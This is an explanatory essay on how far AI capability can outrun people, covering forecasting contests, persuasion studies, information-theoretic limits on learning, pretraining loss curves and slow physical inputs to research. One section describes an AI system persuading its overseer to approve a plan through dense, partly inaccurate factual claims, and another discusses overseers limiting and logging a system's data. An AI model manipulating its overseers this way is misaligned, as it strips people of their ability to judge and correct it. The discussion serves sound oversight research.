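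The most serious one is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024. The AI systems have answered different questions since then, so the institute adjusts for question difficulty to compare the two, a method it admits becomes less reliable with time. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) shows how shaky the comparison is. Thirty-nine superforecasters forecast once, on 21 July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions have been resolved. Between April and August 2026 their published score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, though their forecasts had not changed, because harder questions entered the pool and shifted the scale.

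Superforecasters in the February survey also pointed out that ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one may eventually pass the mark by luck. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply to the July announcement, adds that some market questions are really data questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would address the worst of these problems by allowing AI systems to be compared with current human forecasts.

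Metaculus, a forecasting platform, already runs contests of that kind. In its FutureEval series, ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals, where zero means the two groups did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
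|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals led the bots by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, but that lead had almost vanished a year later. Two equally skilled teams would differ by at least as much as the summer gap about 94 percent of the time (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still outscored every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

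Skill is hard to distinguish from luck when results are this close. Suppose an event has a true probability of 60 percent, and one forecaster says 60 while another says 50. The better forecaster gains 0.09 on the Brier score if the event happens and loses 0.11 if it doesn't, for an average gain of 0.01. Because the score varies so much more than that from question to question, it would take nearly 400 such independent questions before the gain was twice its standard error. The Metaculus Cup, another contest between people and bots, has about fifty questions. A bot came third in the spring of 2026 and another was leading the summer contest on 20 August, but neither result is strong evidence of who is better.

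### The market price as a benchmark

Each market question on ForecastBench comes with a recent price from the platform it was taken from, and the superforecasters saw that price too. Dominus tested whether any forecasters beat that price. Of the 527 with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did demonstrably better, once Dominus accounted for the winners that 527 tests would produce by chance.

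The comparison is a little harsher on forecasters than that makes it sound, because ForecastBench scores them against the price on the day their forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price in the question and somewhat more accurate. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, the two forecasters at the centre of the argument over parity, came closest to beating it. On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 against the market's 0.100. Each of the two would count as better than the market if tested without allowing for the other 525 forecasters. Dominus thinks it is fair to look at them alone because other people had singled them out beforehand.

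ForecastBench tested its own basic models on the same questions with and without the market price. On the benchmark's index, where answering 50 percent every time scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. A model can therefore get a respectable score on market questions while doing almost no forecasting. These basic models lack the search tools and elaborate procedures of the leading entries, so the result doesn't show that Cassi's system just copies the price.

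A market that nobody can beat may be close to the limit of forecasting accuracy. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a study of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, which found that the forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of p percent happened about p percent of the time. But calibration doesn't show how much more accurate forecasts could become. In the warning sign example, a forecaster who hasn't noticed the sign and always says 50 percent scores 0.25, while one who has noticed it gets a better score of 0.09, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

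Some traders say they beat the market with AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post from July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander reports meeting a founder whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. Another founder described beating the stock market by 25 percent. These are the founders' own accounts, and people whose systems lost money are less likely to mention it at a conference.

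Even so, the profits and Dominus's result could both be real. A trader chooses where to bet, while a forecaster on ForecastBench has to answer every question. Half of the market questions there are priced within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. A system could find hundreds of badly priced bets in neglected markets and still add nothing to the average price. The founder with the $2 million told Alexander that the feat couldn't be repeated because the easy money on Kalshi was gone. That sounds like a large advantage in speed and diligence, but perhaps only a modest one in judgment.

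### A ceiling or a point on the way up

When AI systems have only just matched the best people, their performance doesn't show whether they will stop there or surpass them. Alexander calls Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case for this reason, and expects to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

AI forecasters still seem to make avoidable errors. De Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they can't read some web pages that people can, are sometimes too confident, and sometimes misapply probability. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. That view changed partly because of how much research a machine can do. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question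 and followed Vatican newsletters for another, and de Neufville thinks a person would need a week to do what the system does in half an hour.

Forecasts of AI itself suggest that people and machines share some reducible error. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. One surprise at 5 percent proves little, but when forecasts keep missing in the same direction, forecasters could remove some of the error by raising every estimate of AI progress.

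Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would be clearly refuted if AI outperformed current teams of trained people on several hundred geopolitical questions, with both answering at the same time, and if its lead grew as the models improved. The prediction would look much stronger if forecasting scores stayed level for a couple of years while the same models kept getting better at other things. The change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer is too small to be evidence for or against it.

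Researchers can also use current AI systems to test whether forecasts still have room to improve. If people and AI systems with the same information had both removed all their reducible error, both would give the probability q on every question, and averaging their forecasts would change nothing. If the average reliably beats each of them, some room for improvement remains. It would be useful to run this test on questions where the market is unsure, since forecasts on nearly settled questions can't improve much.

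Nobody has yet shown AI meaningfully outperforming trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, so the prediction stands for now. Its premise that people are close to the limit has much weaker support. Even if that premise is true, AI forecasts would still be far cheaper. One that Alexander commissioned took five minutes and cost $8, while a team of superforecasters might take weeks and charge tens of thousands of dollars.

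An overseer deciding whether to approve a plan would mostly want a conditional forecast, which compares what will happen if the plan goes ahead with what will happen if it doesn't. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, about a year before November 2026, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because only one of the two futures happens. Researchers at the institute are trying to get around this with a computer strategy game, in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what difference it makes.

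### Persuasion experiments

Irreducible error does not apply neatly to persuasion, because a persuader tries to change what someone does rather than predict it. If persuasion has a limit, it comes from how firmly people hold on to their beliefs and interests regardless of what anyone tells them. Experimenters can look for this limit by testing whether more capable models are more persuasive.

In 2024 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues compared 24 language models of different sizes, each writing single messages on political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns, and the largest were barely ahead of much smaller ones. Most of their advantage came from staying coherent and on topic, which the best models already did almost perfectly, so the persuasiveness of such messages seems to be approaching a ceiling as models grow.

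The apparent ceiling on how much a model can persuade people turned out to apply to single messages. In a much larger 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with one of 19 models. A conversation changed people's views considerably more than a written message from the same model did. Training a model specifically to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 percent, and changing its instructions raised it by as much as 27 percent. Both mattered more than making the model larger. The most persuasive models worked by making many factual claims, but the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

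*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. In August 2025, the researchers assigned some participants to watch a 30-to-60-second video arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower in-state college fees. Others argued the issue with one of four chatbots, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points over the control group. The chatbots raised it by 20.3 points on average, and even the weakest had a larger effect than the video. On a second issue, the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. This comparison is less reliable because a fault in the survey left the advertisement blank, so the researchers had to estimate its effect by adjusting a figure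 from an earlier study.

An earlier study in a similar setting had found no significant difference between AI and human persuasion, so the newer models probably are more persuasive. But part of the chatbot's advantage over a short video may come from having a conversation, since a video can't respond to viewers, while the typical participant exchanged seven turns with the chatbot, which wrote about 600 words. A fairer test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would compare the chatbots with trained human canvassers given the same amount of time.

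A test of the prediction would also have to ask people to give something up. Chen and colleagues measured opinions immediately after the conversation, and most other studies of AI persuasion also measure attitudes. People sacrifice nothing by changing a survey answer. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize an earlier set of tests on these grounds, noting that some asked people to give up nothing and others only a little, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. A shift in opinion on college fees doesn't show whether a machine could talk someone into handing over their savings, so the prediction has hardly been tested on acts against self-interest.

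### The overseer can be persuaded too

If an AI system proposes a plan to its overseer and argues for it, the system's persuasiveness affects whether the overseer approves it, separately from whether the plan is good.

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on self-interest is less reassuring when applied to oversight, because an overseer who wrongly approves a dangerous plan usually doesn't feel any sacrifice. Approving takes a click, refusing may delay work that colleagues are waiting for, and the misled overseer believes the plan is safe. The system only has to change a belief about a technical matter, which is closer to what the survey experiments measure than to talking someone out of their savings. Trained overseers who expect to be misled may well be harder to persuade than survey participants, but they might work with the same system for months, while the experiments involved short conversations.

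The link Hackenburg and colleagues found between persuasion and inaccuracy is especially awkward for an overseer. The most persuasive and least accurate chatbots produced dense lists of factual claims, which is also what a good technical case looks like. Someone reading such a list at conversational speed can't check more than a few of the claims. Overseers could reduce the danger by having one person question the system and another, who has never spoken to it, decide based on claims that someone has checked.

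## How much can be learned from limited data

The accuracy of a forecast depends on the information it is based on. Information theory, the branch of mathematics Claude Shannon founded in 1948, sets an exact limit on how much any reasoner, however intelligent, can learn from a fixed body of data.

### Counting bits

A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Each bit halves the number of remaining hypotheses, so identifying one of 2^k equally likely hypotheses takes k bits of evidence. Twenty well-chosen questions can single out one possibility in about a million. After ten questions, even a perfect reasoner would have about a thousand left. But a reasoner who already knew that only a thousand of the million were plausible would need just ten questions, so prior knowledge can substitute for data.

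A large file may hold very little information about the question someone wants to answer. Suppose a person tosses a fair coin 100 times, then makes a weighted coin whose chance of landing heads equals the share of heads in those tosses, and tosses it once. The record of the first 100 tosses holds 100 bits, but only about 0.007 bits about the final toss, because the weighted coin is nearly always close to fair. No analysis of the record can raise that figure. The data processing inequality, a theorem, states that anything computed from data carries at most as much information about a question as the data did.

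Noisier measurements require more data for the same precision. Suppose a researcher estimates a drug's effect from blood pressure readings that vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 points. The average of n readings has a typical error of 20/√n, which is 2 points for 100 patients and 0.2 points for 10,000, so ten times the precision requires a hundred times the data. The researcher can't avoid this square-root relationship if the errors are independent, but can reduce the variation in what is measured. If each patient's change from an earlier reading varies by only 5 points, measuring changes in 625 patients gives the same precision as single readings from 10,000. Intelligence may therefore help more in choosing what to measure than in analysing the results.

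Some information is absent from the data. For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the study behind the Fragile Families Challenge, including many whose children's school grades the best algorithm had predicted badly. The algorithm predicted a grade average of 3.15 out of 4 for a boy they call Charles, who reported 1.75. That term, Charles had been attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. The survey data used for the prediction stopped when he was nine, so it could not have included this. Data on more families would have helped researchers learn how the survey answers relate to grades, but would not have reduced the irreducible error, which remains even when that relationship is known exactly. To reduce that error, they would have had to measure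 something else or predict a different outcome. The interviews did not reveal a short list of extra questions that would have made the predictions much better.

Charles's mother found the cause by noticing what he was doing, and his grades recovered after she banned him from the basement. A reasoner that can gather new data is in a much better position than one that has only an old file, though gathering data takes time and money.

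### "That Alien Message"

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2008 story "That Alien Message" that people fall far short of what an ideal reasoner could do with the same evidence. In the story, people in a world with an average IQ of 140 notice the stars changing in a pattern, which turns out to be a message from outside their universe. The message comes in small pieces, and the senders think so slowly that the people have ages to study each piece before the next arrives. They work out a good deal about the senders' physics and then outwit them. The people in the story stand for an AI, and the senders for us.

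Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny part of the information in the available evidence. The story's most disputed example is a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. Yudkowsky says it would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps not as the leading one.

The history of physics offers some support for the general claim. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The mathematics of curved space that Einstein would need dated from 1854, but nobody used it to explain the orbit until he did in 1915. But Einstein also relied on special relativity, which grew out of decades of work on light and electricity, so not all the evidence was available in 1859.

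### The falling apple

In 2023 the blogger titotal concluded that a superintelligence could not deduce general relativity from pictures of a falling apple. Titotal took the example literally, assuming that the superintelligence knows nothing about the world except what is in the pictures. Three frames are enough for one estimate of the apple's acceleration, and the simplest explanation is that things in the picture accelerate downwards. Even Newton's law, under which every mass attracts every other, goes well beyond what is needed to explain the pictures.

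A rough calculation supports this. For an apple that falls for one second, Newton's theory and Einstein's differ by about one part in 10^15 of the distance, a difference roughly the width of an atomic nucleus. If the webcam can locate the apple to within a millimetre, then by the square-root rule, averaging away enough noise to see the difference would take more than 10^22 frames, or about ten trillion years of video at thirty frames a second. The discrepancy between the theories is much easier to see in Mercury's orbit, where it builds up to 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, which nineteenth-century telescopes could detect.

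Defenders of Yudkowsky reply that he claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity, not that it would establish it. That is a fair reading of his words, but it means the footage of the apple contributes very little. An ideal reasoner of the kind he has in mind gives some probability to every theory it can express, so it would be considering general relativity before it saw the first frame.

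A better reply is that no real AI system would start from nothing. A reasoner who already knew that light travels at the same speed for every observer, and that all objects fall at the same rate, would have few simple theories of gravity to choose from, including general relativity. Einstein started with roughly this knowledge. The dispute depends on how much the reasoner already knows and whether the rival theories predict detectably different data. Today's AI systems have learned from a large share of everything people have written, so a reasoner with no prior knowledge watching a webcam is a poor model of them. They are more likely to have trouble choosing between rival theories, since the existing data on many open scientific questions fit several answers. More thought can help a system list better candidates and identify the measurement that would distinguish them, but someone still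 has to take that measurement.

### How loss measures learning

Language models are the best-measured case of learning from data. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. Raschka (2026) explains the usual score in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average score over all tokens is the *loss*, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

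With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 possible bytes would have a loss of exactly 8 bits per byte, according to *Parameter Golf*, an account of a contest to build small language models. The model OpenAI supplied as a starting point had a loss of 1.22. Good prediction is equivalent to good compression, so Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes pretraining as "training a compressor" in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

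Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and summarised the results with a scaling law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The term A/N^a is the loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the loss due to limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow.

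E is the irreducible error, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the earlier text doesn't determine, for example, which name a novelist will give the next character. Hoffmann and colleagues put E at 1.69, which means that a perfect predictor would on average be as uncertain as if it were choosing among about five equally likely tokens. But nobody has observed this floor directly, and when Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024, they got 1.82. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, the loss is 0.25 above E under the original formula and about 0.16 above it under the refitted one.

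In the original formula, ten times as much data would cut that model's loss from about 1.94 to 1.86. This 4 percent fall can reflect a large gain in ability, because loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens are easy to predict. Suppose a mathematical argument runs to 1,000 tokens and depends on one unexpected step. A better model that raises the probability of that step from 1 to 90 percent would usually find the argument, where the earlier model almost never did, but its average loss would be only 0.0045 lower. Small improvements also compound over long tasks. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a hundred steps without error 37 percent of the time, and raising its accuracy on each step to 99.9 percent increases that to 90 percent.

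Pretraining loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt problems and reward it for success. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

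### The loss curves of November 2026

If a shortage of data were holding back pretraining, loss should be levelling off. Outsiders can rarely check this, but Pachocki's post of 22 November 2026 gave the losses of 13 OpenAI models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training data.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain, went from falling 2 percent a year to falling 14 percent a year.

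The steep part of the curve covers less than a year, and there are reasons to read it cautiously. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. However, this change came long before 2026, so it can't easily explain a bend that year. OpenAI also acknowledges that the sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

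Another concern is that newer models may simply have seen more code in training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 models that anyone can download and found that their losses on code, web pages and other text rose and fell together. This reduces the concern, though OpenAI's models might behave differently.

The acceleration may also be a one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and caught up all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research paying off together. This explanation fits the timing well. It implies that the steep fall will slow once OpenAI has caught up, and that the slow progress before 2026 came from OpenAI's own difficulties, not from a limit in the data.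 Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against the computing used in training, which would help to separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing.

Capabilities can improve while pretraining loss stays nearly flat. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining loss, although they came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in those years, almost entirely through later stages of training. Ivanov estimates that, among downloadable models with the same loss, scores rise 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The best downloadable models gain 13.3 points a year, so about half of the progress doesn't appear in the loss. Conversely, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports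 a break in the trend of OpenAI's loss that two capability indexes don't show. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

These gaps matter because Pachocki wants to use loss to slow AI progress. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes his proposal, under which companies would agree on loss limits and not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor their models had reached a set milestone. In response, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve, which also falls over time. He warned, however, that companies held at a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning or use the time to find better training methods. If Ivanov's figures apply to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most halve the pace of progress.

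### Is human text running out?

In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that people had produced about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that AI developers would be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The term B/D^b would then stop shrinking unless developers found other data or trained models to learn more from the data they had.

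AI developers have already learned to get more from limited data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Six years of improvements in data reduced the computing needed to reach a given test score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for improvements in recipes. Some of the gain from data came from larger collections and some from better filtering, which helps in the way that choosing a better measurement of blood pressure helps a medical researcher.

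Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less than small ones. A large model can store almost anything useful, and repeating a small, carefully chosen dataset dozens of times works worse than training on a bigger one of lower average quality. They add that better recipes also made it possible to train large models at all, a benefit their small experiments couldn't measure.

The most discussed way around the data shortage is synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write. The information bound applies here too, so a model that writes about chemistry from memory can't add chemical facts it didn't already have. It can still spell out consequences that were only implicit in its training text, which makes them easier to learn. And if a computer runs the model's programs or checks its proofs, the results add information. Synthetic data should therefore work best in mathematics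 and programming, and worst for facts about the world that nobody has recorded. Patel and Han didn't test synthetic data. They say they have no particular reason to expect it to fail, but that if it did, the main source of pretraining progress would stall.

Not every developer needs synthetic data yet. Microsoft AI (2026) chose to pretrain its MAI-Thinking-1 model without any, using 30 trillion tokens of human-generated material, about a tenth of the stock Villalobos and colleagues estimated.

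Someone who heard or read ten million words a year would have encountered 200 million by the age of twenty, and the model was trained on roughly 100,000 times as many. The comparison is unfair to the model, because people also learn from their senses and start with brains shaped by evolution. Still, it suggests that current training methods learn far less from text than is possible. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of better training algorithms could come as early as 2027. The supply of human text may well run short, but that would not set a known limit on what AI systems can learn.

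### Granting and withholding data

A random 128-bit password is one of 2^128 equally likely possibilities, and a superintelligence with no information about it could only guess. When a system is limited by its data, overseers can have some control over it without being as intelligent as it is. They can decide which databases and instruments it may use, log everything it receives, and withhold whatever its task doesn't require.

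A log also helps overseers judge the system's conclusions, because they can check which rival explanations it would be possible to distinguish using the data. If two theories predict the same readings and the system reports that one is proved, it is either overconfident or using knowledge that isn't in the log. Overseers can ask which it is without following the rest of the system's reasoning. They should examine requests for new measurements just as carefully, since one well-chosen instrument may provide more useful information than a huge archive.

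Overseers may underestimate what a dataset reveals if they judge it by what they could infer from it themselves. In 2018 a student noticed that a public map of exercise routes, made by the fitness company Strava from its users' data, showed the outlines of military bases. Strava presumably hadn't noticed them. If Yudkowsky is right about how much evidence people leave unused, a far more capable reasoner would find many more such patterns, and overseers should assume that seemingly harmless data will reveal more than they expect. Counting the bits a system receives gives a safer limit on what it can learn, but this is useful only for very narrow channels. Ten yes-or-no answers can narrow a system's options by a factor of about a thousand at most, whereas a single webcam picture contains millions of bits.

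It is also hard to remove knowledge from a model once the model has learned it. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training text, but a strong reasoner might reconstruct some of it from related facts. Withholding works best for information that nobody can derive, such as passwords, private records and the results of experiments that have not yet been run. It gives no protection when the answer follows from what the system already has. For example, a capable enough system could prove a theorem from its axioms or find a flaw in a program from its code.

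## Experiments, equipment and other slow inputs

Even a reasoner that had learned everything it could from existing data would sometimes need a new experiment, and experiments take time. In *Thinkism*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2008) used this to argue that a superhuman AI would not transform the world overnight. He was responding to a scenario in which such an AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders custom proteins by email, and two days later has tiny machines that can build better machines. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem by thought alone.

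Kelly's main example is ageing. Nobody can find out how a treatment affects lifespan by reading the literature more carefully, and trials on living things run at the speed of their metabolism. Kelly also says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a collider. That goes too far, since Einstein explained Mercury's orbit using observations that were decades old. Kelly's central claim, which is more modest, is that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal, but would not produce instant results.

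One part of the scenario has since come largely true, in a way that partly supports both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them, and it took minutes or hours where a laboratory might take months. But it had learned from about 170,000 structures that biologists had determined by experiment over half a century.

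Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put the idea in economic terms in the 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force short of planes, which gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He proposes looking in the same way for the other inputs that become scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

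The essay names five things that limit the marginal returns to intelligence. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, summarises them. Experiments take time because the outside world moves at its own speed. Some problems need data that nobody has yet collected. Some systems are too complex to predict. People may resist a change, or the law may require their involvement. And physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

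Amodei is far more optimistic than Kelly, and suggests that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. Amodei argues that intelligence gradually finds ways around the other limits, except for physical laws. Both writers accept that slow inputs exist, but they disagree about how much of the work is really slow and how long it has to stay that way.

### The part that nobody can speed up

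Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, and seven of those years go to trials and other steps that no amount of intelligence can shorten. An AI that did the other three years of work instantly would still need seven years to develop the drug. Unlimited intelligence would therefore speed up development by a factor of 10/7, or about 1.43.

If f is the fixed share of the time and an AI does everything else s times faster, then

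speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. With f at 0.7, an AI that thinks ten times faster gives a speed-up of 1.37, which is already most of the possible gain. The fixed share, f, matters much more than the speed of thought. If f were 0.3, unlimited intelligence could give a speed-up of at most 3.3, and if it were 0.1, at most 10.

It is hard to know what f is. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so a faster designer could have saved at most two days. This seems to support Kelly strongly, but earlier vaccines had usually taken about a decade to develop, and the fastest about four years. Much of the usual decade had been waiting, financial caution and administration. For Covid, developers overlapped stages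 of testing that they would normally have run one after another, and governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The trials themselves, in which tens of thousands of people received injections and researchers counted infections, still took months.

Past practice can therefore make f look much larger than it has to be. But reducing it took an emergency and a great deal of public money, and each mattered at least as much as ingenuity.

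### Two inputs in one formula

Amdahl's law assumes that a project divides into separate stages. Economists often use a more general formula, in which one input can partly make up for a shortage of another:

Y = [aI^r + (1 − a)P^r]^(1/r)

Here Y is output, I is intelligence, P is the physical input, such as laboratories and machines, and a is the weight on intelligence. The number r describes how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually convert it into the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − r). When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a lot of one can make up for having very little of the other. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and each loses most of its value without the other.

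Take r = −1 and a = 0.5, which makes σ equal to 0.5. The formula simplifies to

Y = 2IP / (I + P)

If I and P both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much intelligence raises it to 1.82, a hundred times as much raises it to 1.98, and unlimited intelligence raises it only to 2. The drug example is a case of the same formula, with r = −1, P = 1 and a weight of 0.3 on intelligence. Output is then 1/(0.7 + 0.3/I), which is Amdahl's law with a fixed share of 0.7.

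Whenever the inputs are complements, output has a limit, which may be close or very far away. These figures all assume equal weights and a fixed physical input.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the intelligence | Output with unlimited intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.83 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 512 |
| 1 or more | 3.16 or more | no limit |

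After a tenfold increase in intelligence, an economy with an elasticity of 0.6 would look fairly similar to one with an elasticity of 0.9, although the first would be close to its limit and the second would have barely begun to approach its own. Small increases therefore provide little evidence about where the limit is. The limit also depends on the weight on intelligence, a. With r = −1, unlimited intelligence multiplies output by 1/(1 − a), which is 10 when a is 0.9 but only 1.02 when a is 0.02.

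### Saturation and weak links

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the economist Ioana Marinescu apply this formula to the whole economy. They put work that people could do remotely in an intelligence sector and work that requires someone or something on site in a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, even though both demand a lot of thought.

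One argument is that intelligence helps by reducing waste. A better controller lets a factory use more of its machines' capacity, but once nothing is wasted, improving the controller further adds nothing. Kording's *Intelligence saturation* compares this with a baseball player whose brain improves without limit. The player would still miss balls that are too fast or too far away, because arms move only so quickly. Similarly, Kording says, new cures require trials on human subjects, whose supply grows slowly.

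In Kording and Marinescu's main scenario, the elasticity, which measures how easily intelligence replaces physical inputs, is 0.6. With equal weights, that would cap output at 2.83 times its starting level. But nobody has measured this elasticity, which Kording calls the key parameter. He and Marinescu took the figure from studies of capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles a physical input and labour resembles intelligence. The match is loose, because factory workers do physical work as well as exercise judgment.

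There is also indirect evidence that returns to intelligence diminish. According to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, research productivity has fallen by 8 to 10 percent a year, even though the number of researchers has grown and their computers have kept improving. Computers and communications technology added at most about one percentage point to annual growth, even at their peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3 percent of their time.

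This evidence fits their theory, but it also fits others. Research productivity could be falling because the easy discoveries are gone, which would happen even with unlimited laboratories. Workers in the Danish study had had little time to reorganise their jobs around chatbots, which were much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Kording and Marinescu also note that patents in computing and electronics are an exception, having become more innovative since the 1980s. They suggest that returns may hold up better where people use intelligence to improve intelligence itself.

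The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti reach a similar conclusion by dividing work into many complementary tasks. Output depends heavily on the tasks that people or machines do worst, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links. If ten tasks matter equally and r is −1, making nine of them unlimited raises output tenfold, and any further increase requires improving the tenth. Jones and Tonetti fitted a model of this kind to American economic history and projected that automation would speed up growth, but slowly. Output would be about 4 percent higher by 2040 than without the acceleration, and about 19 percent higher by 2060.

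In such a model, getting better at a task that machines already do well adds little, while automating one more weak link can add a lot. Reducing the share of work that machines can't do from 10 percent to 1 percent raises the limit from tenfold to a hundredfold. The projection therefore depends on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and economic data from before capable AI agents existed may not predict that well.

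### Getting round a slow input

Running many slow experiments at once can produce discoveries more often, even though each experiment takes just as long. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. If every trial took seven years and a company tested one drug at a time, it would wait 70 years on average for its first success. Testing ten at once would give it a 65 percent chance of at least one success within seven years. This matters for Amodei's forecast because the forecast is about the rate of discovery.

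Parallel trials also need ten times as many patients, nurses and doses, so physical inputs become scarce instead of time. They don't help when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Five seven-year experiments that must run in order take 35 years, however many laboratories are available.

Intelligence probably helps more by choosing better experiments. If a better understanding of biology raised a drug's chance of success from one in ten to one in two, the same trials would produce five times as many drugs without running any faster. As in Luuk's simulation, this gain runs out, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

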